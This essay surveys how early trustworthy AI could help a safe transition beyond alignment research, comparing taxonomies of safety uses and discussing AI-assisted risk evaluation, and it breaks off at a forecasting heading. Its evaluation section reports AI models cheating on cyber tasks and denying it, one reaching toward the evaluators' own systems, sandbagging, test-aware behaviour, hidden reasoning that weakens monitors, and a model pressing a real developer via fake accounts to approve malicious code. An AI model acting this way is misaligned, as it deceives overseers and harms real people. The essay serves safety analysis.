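# What early trustworthy AI could do for a safe transition besides alignment research

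## What is early trustworthy AI, and why use it for more than alignment research?

Early trustworthy AI is artificial intelligence that has roughly human ability across much intellectual work and is reliable enough for people to give it tasks on which safety depends. The idea comes from the debate about existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses the ability to shape its own future. Many people who work on AI safety see superintelligence, AI that far outperforms the best human minds at nearly everything, as a grave source of that risk. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, calls the risks of such systems "potentially catastrophic" in *AI progress and recommendations*. The central fear is loss of control, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer correct them or switch them off. Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their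 developers intend, and it includes methods for overseeing systems while they run.

A common plan for avoiding loss of control is to have earlier, weaker AI systems do much of the alignment research. The same systems could also do other protective work, such as measuring the dangers of new models and strengthening the world's defenses against attack. Writers on AI safety have given these jobs less attention.

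### Able enough and trusted enough

Ability is what a system can do at its best, while trust concerns what people can count on it to do when the task matters and nobody watches every step. A system can easily have ability without deserving trust, and the reverse. A model might be able to find every flaw in a hospital's network but report only half of them when given the job. A spell-checker deserves complete trust but would be no help with that job.

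Developers can justify trusting a system by aligning it so that it wants to do the job properly, restricting it so that it has few chances to do harm, or checking its work. The easier the work is to check, the less they need to trust the system. A mathematical proof that a computer can verify line by line requires almost no trust in whoever wrote it, while advice on whether a government should halt a training run requires a great deal, since nobody can test the advice without living through the result. "Trustworthy" is therefore a weaker condition than "aligned", because developers can safely use a system whose motives they doubt on work they can verify.

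As of December 2026, AI meets the ability condition for some work but not for the rest. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that the abilities of public models that matter for AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure. Claude writes 90% of the code at its developer, Anthropic, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). Google said in April that AI generated 75% of its new code, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). But when OpenAI's staff delegate research tasks of two to four hours, agents finish only 46% without help, as Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

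### The capability frontier and the safety range

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* uses a simple model with one developer and one scale that runs from weak AI to superintelligence. A system's place on the scale depends on its skills and the powers people give it, such as access to money or the internet. The developer's capability frontier is the most powerful system it has built or deployed so far. Its safety range extends up to the most powerful system it could build or deploy safely. To stay safe, the developer has to keep the frontier inside the range.

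Carlsmith names three "security factors" that determine whether a developer can keep its capability frontier within the range it can handle safely. Safety progress raises the upper limit of that range. Risk evaluation shows the developer where the frontier and the limit are, and where the next step would land. Capability restraint lets the developer hold the frontier still. He compares the situation to exploring a dark cave, parts of which are covered in a slime that releases poison gas when touched. The explorers have a heat lamp that melts the slime (safety progress), a weak flashlight for seeing it (risk evaluation), and the ability to stand still until the way is clear (capability restraint). A better lamp is not enough if they can't see the slime or can't stop walking.

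The model leaves out a great deal. One reader of the next essay in the series, *AI for AI safety*, commented that "safety range" is ambiguous. It could mean the strongest system a company could deploy safely if it did everything right, or the strongest it can deploy safely given how large companies actually behave, which may be far weaker. The reader also doubted that the frontier and the safety range deserve separate treatment, because many measures move both. Carlsmith granted that they are not independent but kept the model because risk grows with capability and the ability to make systems safe has to keep up. The ambiguity is real, but it is useful because it highlights the gap between what a company could do safely and what it will do. Better evaluation and better institutions address this gap, while alignment research mostly does not.

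### Two feedback loops

Research labor moves both the frontier and the range, and AI supplies a growing share of that labor. In what Carlsmith calls the AI capabilities feedback loop, developers use their models to build more capable models, which then do the same work better. In the AI safety feedback loop, they use safe models to strengthen the security factors. That lets them safely use more capable models, which can strengthen the security factors further.

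A developer that runs only the capabilities loop can push its frontier past the limit of its safety range. In an invented example, the frontier starts three units below the limit, and people working without AI raise both by one unit a year, so the margin stays at three. If AI instead takes over capabilities research while people keep doing the safety work themselves, the frontier might rise by one unit in the first year, two in the second and four in the third. The margin is still three after the first year and two after the second, and the frontier passes the limit during the third. Any steadily accelerating frontier overtakes a limit that rises at a constant rate, and a wider starting margin only delays the crossing. The developer might not notice, because its evaluators also work at the old pace and the models may change several times between assessments. Once the frontier passes the limit,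 systems that the developer cannot reliably control are doing the research that produces their successors.

AI is already speeding up the development of more capable AI, though how much is uncertain. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewing staff. The team estimated that Anthropic now improves its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, as Lorica (2026) pointed out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The team tentatively attributes 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that the team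 found most informative.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers an explosive acceleration far from inevitable, even after a twofold speed-up. He broke the feedback loop into three steps: better models supply more research labor, more labor adds to total research effort, and more effort yields better models. He concluded that better models supply much more labor than he had thought. He changed his view only slightly on whether labor alone can raise total effort, since experiments also need computing power. A twofold speed-up without an obvious bottleneck rules out the strongest claims that computing power will hold research back, but computing power could still become the constraint later.

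If the safety loop runs too, it can keep the frontier inside the range by raising the limit faster than the frontier climbs. It can also restrain the capabilities loop by giving people the knowledge and means to hold the frontier where it is. In the invented example, the margin would stay at three indefinitely if AI labor sped up safety work as much as capabilities work. Carlsmith notes that restraint also limits safety work, which stops getting stronger AI help once developers stop building stronger models.

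### The sweet spot

Carlsmith uses "sweet spot" to mean the range of ability in which AI can do the most for safety at a tolerable risk. The range starts where models become able to improve the security factors radically, provided that people can draw that ability out of them. It ends where models gain a real chance of disempowering humanity despite the countermeasures people have taken. Better countermeasures raise the upper limit, and AI labor can help build them. The lower limit may differ by task, since helping rivals negotiate could well require less ability than alignment research does.

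The band matters most if people can slow AI development only for a limited time in total. A six-month delay before AI reaches the band gives people six months of mostly human work. The same delay inside the band also provides the labor of a great many capable AIs doing research. Above the band, that help comes from systems that could take over, and people must trust them not to. This is an argument for saving delays until AI reaches the band, but Carlsmith is wary of pressing it. A society that practices slowing down early may find it easier to slow down later. Developers who race ahead and promise to slow down at the last moment also give others good reason to doubt them.

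It is far from certain that the band exists. The skills that would let AI overpower people may arrive at the same time as the skills that would transform safety work, or before them. Anyone who expects this has reason to agree with Connor Leahy and colleagues, who argued in 2024 that developers must solve alignment before they can safely use AI for that work. Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) raises a different problem. There may be no clear interval between AI that can do expert research and powerful agents at work everywhere, because models are expert in some domains and mediocre in others, and the economy absorbs them unevenly. If so, a developer could not tell exactly when it had entered the band, and would struggle to plan a pause around it.

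The band may also exist but pass too quickly to use. The time a developer spends in it is its width divided by the speed at which frontier capabilities advance, and the evidence on that speed conflicts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared forecasts with records of real work inside the companies. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, he found that extrapolations from benchmarks give lengths 33 times those OpenAI sees internally. If real work is the better guide, developers will cross the band more slowly than the popular charts imply, but they are also further from reaching it.

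Carlsmith's remaining worry is that people will have enough time but fail to get useful work out of the models, either because they cannot tell good work from bad or because the models sabotage it. Some of this difficulty appears even without sabotage. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, an important part of risk evaluation, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, works best where a computer can check the answer. Much capabilities research consists of raising a measurable score, whereas safety work often depends on judgment. AI may therefore become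 useful for capabilities research first, in which case the frontier would already be moving fast when the band opens.

### What alignment research leaves undone

Carlsmith ranks alignment research first among the uses of early AI. The case for the other uses is compatible with that ranking, since it starts from what alignment research cannot provide, however well AI does it.

One such thing is time, because even tireless researchers must wait for experiments to finish, and a developer with rivals may not let them wait long. OpenAI admits that it cannot assume safety work will keep pace with capabilities. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called on companies to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). The company's own experience suggests that a slowdown inside one firm achieves little. In July 2026,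 after its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In August it placed tighter controls on its Astra models, and computing power for their training and experiments fell by a further 59% in a week. Work on other models used about 85% of the computing power this freed.

Alignment may also be too hard to solve in whatever time people can secure. Carlsmith distinguishes "victory", in which humanity gets the main benefits of superintelligence without losing control, from "costly non-failure", in which it keeps control by giving up some of those benefits. In that case only costly non-failure is possible, and it requires restraint, so a plan consisting only of alignment research would not help.

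Each developer has its own frontier and safety range, so a careful company can stay within its range while a careless one exceeds its own. Fear of the careless company also tempts the careful one to hurry. Publishing an alignment method helps because it can extend everyone's range, but a rival may skip the method if it costs money or slows the product. Protection against that rival has to come from outside the careful company's laboratory, through enforceable agreements and by making the world hard for a rogue system to attack.

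Someone must also judge when the next step is safe, and people already disagree about this. Anthropic sets thresholds for how far AI may speed up its research before further precautions apply. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed its early warning threshold. In early November Anthropic said that a dramatic acceleration of progress was close, according to Europa Press. Days later METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), read the evidence as showing that Anthropic had already passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". A perfect alignment technique would not have settled this dispute, which is about how fast research is moving and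 what should count as an alarm.

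## How have the possible uses been sorted?

AI could help provide time, outside judgment and protection against careless rivals, but these goals cover many different jobs. Since 2022, at least five groups of writers have tried to sort them. Their lists overlap a good deal, but each starts from a different question, which affects which jobs look central or minor.

An example helps to tell the schemes apart. Suppose two rival countries sign a treaty that caps the computing power anyone may use to train a single AI model. Neither will admit the other's inspectors to its data centers, because they would learn its trade secrets. The countries therefore agree to use an AI inspector, which reads everything on the machines and checks it against the treaty. The only information that leaves the data center is the inspector's verdict, either "compliant" or "not compliant".

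### One company's dilemma

The oldest scheme comes from *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (Karnofsky, 2022), which imagines a company, Magma, that could within a year build transformative AI, powerful enough to remake science and the economy. Magma would then have between six months and two years to take precautions before anyone else was likely to deploy such AI. Using its systems could cause a catastrophe if they are misaligned, which Karnofsky calls "action risk", but holding back could let somebody less careful cause one ("inaction risk").

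Karnofsky sorts the uses of Magma's safer systems by how they would lower these risks:

- **Defense, deterrence and "hardening":** safe systems patch security holes, watch for dangerous activity and compete with rogue systems for money and influence.
- **Alignment:** they help to make the next, stronger systems safe.
- **Coordination:** they help companies and governments design ways to monitor one another, and produce evidence of the danger.
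- **Enforcement:** they help a government to detect and stop dangerous projects, if necessary by military means.
- **Advice:** they come up with better plans and better arguments for them.

He does not expect equal results from all five. Hardening works only while the safe systems and the people and resources behind them are together at least as powerful as the unsafe systems. Each round of hardening therefore gains limited time, which Magma has to use to build something stronger that is still safe. Alignment could nearly eliminate action risk if it went well enough, and Magma could also reduce inaction risk by sharing its methods with competitors.

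The inspector belongs to two of these categories. Designing a way to check a rival without seeing its secrets is coordination, while catching a violation is enforcement. Karnofsky seems to separate the two by how dangerous they are. He warns that enforcement raises many concerns of its own, and in the same paragraph he mentions mind uploading and brain-computer interfaces, which aren't forms of enforcement but could also be powerful and dangerous.

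### Problems that would outlast alignment

Karnofsky wrote about a company on the verge of building transformative AI. Finnveden (2024), in *Non-alignment project ideas for making transformative AI go well*, wrote for individuals looking for useful projects to take up before such AI arrives. He collected projects that would be especially valuable if transformative AI came within about ten years, leaving out those mainly about aligning or controlling AI and those mainly about engineered pandemics. He sorted the rest by the problem they address:

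- governance during explosive technological growth;
- epistemics, or how people reach correct and well-considered beliefs;
- the sentience and rights of digital minds;
- backup plans in case misaligned AI ends up in power, such as nudging its dispositions in a better direction beforehand;
- cooperative AI, which concerns how AI systems and the people they assist bargain with one another.

These are mostly jobs for people, and Finnveden tags each with the skills it needs. AI does some of the work in a few of them. One of his favorites is founding an organization that uses AI to investigate important questions.

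Most of the projects would still be worthwhile if aligned AI were guaranteed, so the list is a good guide to the problems that alignment alone would leave unsolved. The governance installment, Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024), considers what would happen if world output doubled in a single year, which would be growth about thirty times faster than now. If invention sped up by the same factor, a century of new technology would arrive in little more than three years, possibly including cheap nuclear weapons and swarms of small, deadly drones. A few people inside an AI company might also use its systems to overthrow a government, which would be easier if the AI obeyed them perfectly.

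Finnveden covers the inspector in two places in his governance category, both times as something for a person to design. He asks how competitors such as the United States and China could watch each other closely enough to rule out secret AI research. He also considers monitoring that would detect one key fact, such as whether someone is building a bomb, and record nothing else.

### Sorting by what AI would improve

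By 2025 the question had become what the AI itself should do. Carlsmith sorts its possible tasks by the security factor they strengthen. He puts automated alignment research under safety progress. He puts designing and running tests, helping to write safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use), and creating deliberately flawed models for study under risk evaluation. He singles out forecasting because every forecast can eventually be checked against what happens, which makes it easier to train and judge an AI forecaster.

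Carlsmith's uses of AI for capability restraint include advice that makes a single developer more cautious, negotiation, communication about the risks, and technology for enforcing limits. He groups everything else that helps a civilization cope, such as health, wealth, institutions, and wisdom, under "backdrop capacity". He expects AI to improve this capacity but doubts that safety efforts should target it, because its influence on loss of control is so diffuse. One reader replied that raising the wisdom of particular decision-makers would have a much less diffuse effect, and recommended training AI advisors for them. Karnofsky had given advisors their own category.

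Carlsmith also counts defense as safety progress, including better cybersecurity, watching for rogue AI, tools that detect manipulation, and countermeasures against biological weapons. This follows from his definition, since a developer can safely deploy a more powerful system if the world is harder for that system to attack. The grouping works well in a simplified model with one developer. It works less well with several, because a well-defended power grid also resists a rogue system from a company that has made no safety progress. Defense can even weaken restraint, because countries might deter one another from racing by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. Carlsmith notes that some versions of this threat rely on cyberattacks, which better security would make less effective.

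The inspector falls under capability restraint, where Carlsmith lists trustworthy inspection that preserves privacy. Although it measures something, it isn't risk evaluation, because it finds only whether the operator kept to the cap. Somebody else must already have judged that training above the cap is dangerous.

In the same month Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt divided the field by the steps people take in dealing with any threat. People have to identify the challenge and a strategy for meeting it, coordinate on the strategy, and carry it out. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) matches a cluster of AI applications to each step:

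- **Epistemic applications** include forecasting, fact-checking and help with hard philosophical questions.
- **Coordination-enabling applications** include negotiation, checking and enforcing treaties, and monitoring for dangerous weapons without general surveillance.
- **Risk-targeted applications** include automated AI safety research, stronger information security and systems that watch for new pandemic pathogens.

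They suggest, as one example, that AI systems could serve as arms inspectors that both sides trust not to leak secrets. Some agreements fail only because nobody trusts the others to keep them, even though everyone would accept the terms. Such inspectors would remove that obstacle.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also warn that coordination tools could help a small clique seize and keep power, make extortion more credible, or commit humanity to a choice before it is wise enough to choose well. *Defense-favoured coordination design sketches* likewise calls it "somewhat fraught" to speed up coordination technology in general and recommends carefully chosen tools instead. The inspector, for example, can read everything in a data center and report one fact about it, but with different instructions it could report which customers oppose the government.

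### A task list for a company short of time

The most recent scheme is an emergency plan in the alignment roadmap that accompanies *AI 2040 Plan A*, a 2026 proposal for getting through the arrival of superintelligence. The roadmap assumes that the leading company has between one and twelve months of lead time, much less than Plan A assumes. Lead time is the period a developer can spend on safety before a less careful rival catches up. The company is working toward a "handoff", the point at which people let AI systems manage further AI development and its risks.

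The roadmap therefore sorts jobs by what the company needs before that point. Safety research comes first. Gaining lead time comes next, which includes helping the government keep powerful AI from spreading, building technology to verify agreements, and demonstrating the dangers so that others will accept a delay. The company also has to improve the AI's own reasoning on questions whose answers are hard to check, and prepare for the handoff itself. The remaining jobs are specialized, such as biodefense, cyberdefense and research into enhancing human intelligence.

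The inspector belongs under buying lead time. The roadmap includes almost exactly this device, an AI that monitors an agreement and reports a single bit of information about compliance. Weapons research is in the same group because it too might gain the company or its country some extra months. The group therefore covers both an inspector that depends on a rival's consent and missiles for destroying the rival's data centers.

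The roadmap's goal in improving AI reasoning is AI whose judgment people could safely defer to. Forethought's epistemic cluster sounds similar, but Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt mainly want to help people see their situation more clearly. Defense ranks low in the roadmap because the company expects to hand over to much stronger systems soon, which leaves little time to strengthen the world's defenses. According to the roadmap, defense would matter more in plans with more time.

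### The schemes side by side

Nearly everything on these lists fits into five categories: safety progress (which includes alignment research), risk evaluation, capability restraint, defense, and civilizational competence. Civilizational competence is how well a society's institutions, knowledge and judgment handle hard problems.

| Scheme | Safety progress | Risk evaluation | Capability restraint | Defense | Civilizational competence |
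|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | Alignment | Evidence of danger, under coordination | Coordination; enforcement | Defense, deterrence and hardening | Advice |
| Finnveden | Left out by design; backup plans come closest | Capability tests, under governance | Slowdowns and ways to verify them, under governance | Control of destructive weapons, under governance | Epistemics; cooperative AI; the rest of governance |
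| Carlsmith | Automated alignment research | Tests, safety cases, forecasting | Caution, coordination, enforcement, public attitudes | Hardening the world, under safety progress | Backdrop capacity |
| Forethought | Automated safety research, under risk-targeted | Forecasting, under epistemic | Negotiation and treaty verification, under coordination-enabling | Information security and pathogen monitoring, under risk-targeted | Fact-checking and philosophy, under epistemic |
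| AI 2040 roadmap | Safety research; better AI reasoning; most handoff preparation | Demonstrations of danger, under buying lead time | Most of buying lead time | Biodefense and cyberdefense, under other work | Study of society after superintelligence, under handoff preparation |

The inspector is under capability restraint in every row, even though the writers disagree about what to call it. Two other items fit none of the five columns. The first is Finnveden's concern for digital minds, which is about what people might owe to AI systems, whereas the columns are about protecting people. The second is human enhancement, which Karnofsky, Carlsmith and the roadmap all mention but none clearly assigns to a category. It would produce more capable people, who could then work on anything in the table.

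Some people consider enhancement the most important item. According to a statement from early 2024 that Carlsmith quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), believe that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its present level of intelligence. They think humanity should enhance human minds first and leave alignment to the smarter people this produces. On that view, most items in the table are premature, and restraint is urgent because enhancement would take a long time.

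The agreement between the schemes is weaker evidence than it looks, because their authors know one another's work. Finnveden thanks Karnofsky, Carlsmith and Cotton-Barratt for discussions, and Carlsmith thanks Cotton-Barratt in his notes. The lists may be similar because they reflect the actual structure of the problem, or because a small group of people has been discussing these ideas with one another.

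### Do the categories describe the problem or the debate?

The alignment researcher John Wentworth raised a similar doubt in the comments on Carlsmith's essay. He argued that good categories reflect a pattern in the thing they describe, but that Carlsmith's reflect a pattern in what people say about using AI for safety, which depends more on social dynamics than on how future AI systems will behave.

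Wentworth was thinking mainly of the last part of Carlsmith's essay, which sorts the main objections to the whole idea into failures to evaluate the AI's work, sabotage, and the danger that any AI able to help could also take over. He agreed that most objections he hears fall into these groups, but thought it would be useful to classify the ways the project could fail instead of the objections to it.

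He also had doubts about the security factors. They leave open whose safety range and whose frontier they describe, which matters because humanity's survival depends on every developer staying within its safety range. They also leave open who evaluates the risk, how the findings reach the people in charge, and why those people would act on them. He found only the division between risk evaluation and the other two factors reasonable, because finding out how things stand and changing them are different activities in almost any problem.

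Carlsmith accepted that he might be leaning too heavily on the existing discussion, but he asked Wentworth to name a consideration that the section on objections had missed or a mistake it had made. He pointed out that his preceding essay, *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, had already discussed multiple developers with different ranges and frontiers. He had tried more complicated schemes and decided against them, and he had left out who does the evaluating on purpose, as too much detail. Beyond that, he thought the choice was largely a matter of taste, which the scheme's usefulness in later essays might settle. He has kept to it since. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the tenth essay of the series, starts from the same three factors. (He works at Anthropic but writes the essays in a personal capacity.)

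Carlsmith's request for specifics was fair, and the treatment of defense is one answer. By Wentworth's standard, a category should let people infer something about the world that they would otherwise have to work out case by case. Defense meets this standard because it works even against attackers who haven't agreed to anything. Restraint works only if developers accept a limit or a government can impose one, and risk evaluation changes nothing until someone with authority acts on the result. Knowing that the inspector belongs to restraint, for example, lets people infer that it is useless without a treaty. Classifying defense as safety progress hides this kind of difference, which is a good reason to keep the two categories separate.

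### One problem or every catastrophe?

The schemes also differ in purpose. Carlsmith's phrase "AI for AI safety" covers uses of AI that make civilization better at dealing with the alignment problem. Forethought's title refers instead to existential security, a condition in which the risk of existential catastrophe from any source is low and stays low. A system that stops people from ordering the ingredients of a deadly virus belongs on both lists, but for different reasons. Carlsmith includes biodefense because a rogue AI might use a biological weapon. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt would want the system just as much if only human terrorists ever attempted such an attack.

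Their wider aim also includes uses that have little to do with rogue AI. For instance, they want AI to help with moral philosophy, because humanity could make a subtle but catastrophic moral error even with perfectly obedient machines. An aim this wide is hard to limit. They note that if hunger makes war more likely and war makes existential catastrophe more likely, then AI that improves crop yields lowers existential risk. They deal with this by guessing that the highest priorities fall within their three clusters.

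Carlsmith's narrower aim makes the safety feedback loop easier to see because it excludes uses such as improving harvests, which do not help people use stronger AI safely. He also contrasts his aim with "d/acc", a broader proposal to favor defensive technologies of all kinds over harmful ones. But the narrower aim gives no reason to prepare for a coup by people whose AI does exactly what they ask, or for a pandemic that somebody starts without AI's help.

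### One decisive act or many small ones

An older approach looked for a single use, a "pivotal act", instead of sorting many. A pivotal act is an action, taken with the help of a powerful AI system, that drastically improves humanity's prospects of surviving advanced AI. MIRI described a strategy of this kind in 2017. Yudkowsky has said that if somebody could build a powerful AI that carried out a pivotal feat of engineering with a less than even chance of killing over a billion people, he would accept the offer.

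Those odds make sense only for someone who thinks humanity is otherwise almost certain to die. Carlsmith objects that people who discuss pivotal acts tend to assume this without saying so, though he adds that they can avoid the problem by discussing only the cases in which disaster really is the default. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a more basic criticism in 2022. He wrote that the risk from unaligned AI can fall greatly without any particular act being pivotal, and that searching for such an act leads to unrealistic stories about the future and about what AI companies should do. Carlsmith agrees, and suggests that the world might be saved by a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts", the combined effect of many improvements by many people and AI systems.

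The inspector would fail as a pivotal act, since one machine in one data center does not end a race. It could still matter a great deal as part of a system that also had a treaty, a record of where the advanced chips are, and governments willing to respond to a "not compliant" report. No AI in such a system would need the power to remake the world, so the failure of any one would be less likely to be fatal. Christiano's argument does not guarantee that the small improvements will add up in time. Even a large number of them would not be enough if one careless developer could destroy everyone and none of them affected that developer.

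## Can AI judge risk well enough to inform a decision to pause or continue?

A cap on training helps only if someone has worked out which models are dangerous enough to need one. A company has to make the same judgment when it decides whether to release a model or start training the next. Evaluators have to test what the model can do, audit how it behaves, set out an argument that it is safe and forecast what its successor will be able to do. Then someone with authority has to act on the result. AI already does part of the evaluators' work and matches human experts at some of it. The evidence is thinnest on rare events and on models that behave differently when a task looks like a test, where a decision to pause would depend on it most.

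### Testing what a model can do

Evaluators usually measure a model's abilities by giving it tasks with answers they can check, such as retrieving a protected file from a simulated network. AI helps most with the volume of this work, since it can run thousands of attempts and read every record. It has helped less with designing tests, since none of the new ones models devised for METR proved useful.

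A model can distort its score in either direction. It scores too high if it cheats, for example by finding the answer to a hacking task somewhere instead of breaking into the network. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating by five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, 2026). AISI uses a monitor to search the records for cheating, and treats its counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. In one test, a setup mistake had made the task impossible. The model kept trying to cheat, and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems.

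A model scores too low if it "sandbags", or underperforms on purpose. AISI found in 2025 that models can sometimes do this when told to, but saw no evidence that they do it unprompted, according to *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), by the law firm CMS. When people are deciding whether to pause, a score that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high, because they won't take precautions against an ability they think the model lacks.

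### Auditing how it behaves

An audit tests what a model tends to do when it has a choice, such as whether it lies to cover up a mistake. Petri, a tool Anthropic released in 2025, automates this with two other models. One, the auditor, poses as the user, fakes the results of any software the audited model tries to run, and steers the conversation over many turns. The other scores the transcript for deception and other worrying behavior. People only have to describe the scenarios, so a small team can try far more of them than it could by hand.

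Anthropic's newer audits also examine the model's internal activity. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, an investigator with tools for reading that activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10 for awareness of being tested. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects this awareness to something the model chose to do. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures and criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behavior. If a model behaves better because it suspects a test, the audit is too optimistic, and readers cannot tell by how much.

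AISI's figure is higher still. In its pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation in 96% of cases, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The figures are compatible because AISI counted every case in which the model considered the possibility, whether or not this changed what it did. A person who suspects that an odd request is a test may still answer it honestly, and likewise the tests in that 96% may still be informative.

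In a small experiment for *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2, which is Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, a task with a tempting shortcut. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but it shows how a model could cheat about a fifth as often in a test as it does elsewhere.

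Evaluators often try to tell whether suspicion affected a model's choice by reading the reasoning it writes before acting. That is becoming less reliable too. AISI gave models mathematics problems to solve without writing any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for the previous best model. A model that can reason this much without writing it down can also do more planning that evaluators can't see. In the AISI report on these results, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehavior are weakening, some faster than they expected.

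A model can also behave worse because it suspects it is being tested. In July 2026 AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The model had access to the real internet and ran without the safeguards of Anthropic's public models. In nine of 43 runs it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

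*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) re-created the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often decided, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The paper therefore advises evaluators to count bad behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Newer models behaved better, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Anyone deciding whether to release those models needs to know which explanation is right.

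### How much a passed test is worth

Suppose a company thinks there is a 5% chance that its new model is dangerous. Its test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models with the same 5% risk, 50 would be dangerous, and the test would flag 40 of them. It would also flag 95 of the 950 safe models. So 40 of the 135 flagged models, or about 30%, would be dangerous. The other 865 models would pass, including 10 dangerous ones, so a pass lowers the risk to about 1.2%.

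Now suppose dangerous models often recognize the test and behave well, so the test catches only 30% of them. It flags 15 of the 50, and still flags 95 safe ones. Of the 890 models that pass, 35 are dangerous. That is about 3.9%, compared with 5% before the test, so the company learns very little from a pass. A flag is also weaker evidence than before, since only about 14% of the flagged models are dangerous.

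This can make the test useless for the decision. Suppose the company will proceed only if the risk is below 2%. With the better test, it should go ahead after a pass and stop after an alarm. With the worse test, the risk is above 2% after either result, so the company should stop regardless. If its managers treat a pass as permission to go ahead, testing is worse than not testing.

More tests help if they fail independently. Two independent passes on the better test would lower the risk to about 0.3%. But a model that recognizes one test will probably recognize a similar one, in which case the second pass lowers the risk by almost nothing.

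The fall from 80% to 30% is invented, but peralice's numbers show that a fall of this size is possible. If attempts are independent, four of them have an 81% chance of exposing a model that cheats 34% of the time, but only a 25% chance of exposing one that cheats 7% of the time. The evaluator could restore the 81% chance by running about 23 attempts, but only if the model still sometimes cheats when it suspects a test.

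AISI's 96% is a reason to doubt that a test catches as many dangerous models as its designers hope, but it doesn't measure the share the test actually catches. Measuring that would require a collection of models already known to be dangerous. The closest substitute is a set of deliberately flawed models, which Carlsmith wants AI to help create. An audit team can count how many of these it catches, though a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arose on its own in training.

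### Making the case for safety

Someone still has to explain why the results show that a model is safe enough. Other industries do this with a safety case. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and others, including carmakers and healthcare providers, adopted it later.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes an argument of this kind. Its misalignment section rests on eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that undetected severe misalignment is very unlikely. An argument gets weaker with each claim that must be true, and eight independent claims that are each 95% certain have only about a 66% chance of all being true. Anthropic's argument is stronger than this calculation suggests because some of its claims are backups in case others fail. One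 backup is that the company would be "somewhat likely" to mitigate catastrophic harm even from severe misalignment it had missed.

Backups help less if a single error can undermine several claims at once. A model that recognizes tests might hide its abilities and also pass the alignment assessment, which would undermine both claims above. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its argument and concedes that models may recognize evaluations more often than it believes.

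AI is probably more useful for finding flaws in a safety case than for writing one, though it can write one quickly. People can check a specific flaw that a model points out, whereas a well-written safety case may omit something that no reader thinks of. If the AI finds no flaw, that is only weak evidence that there is none, because it may have missed one. Anthropic has Claude review its risk assessment and includes the review in the report.

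METR staff also reviewed it, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge its reasoning but could not check for themselves that the tests had gone as described. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

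### Forecasting the next model

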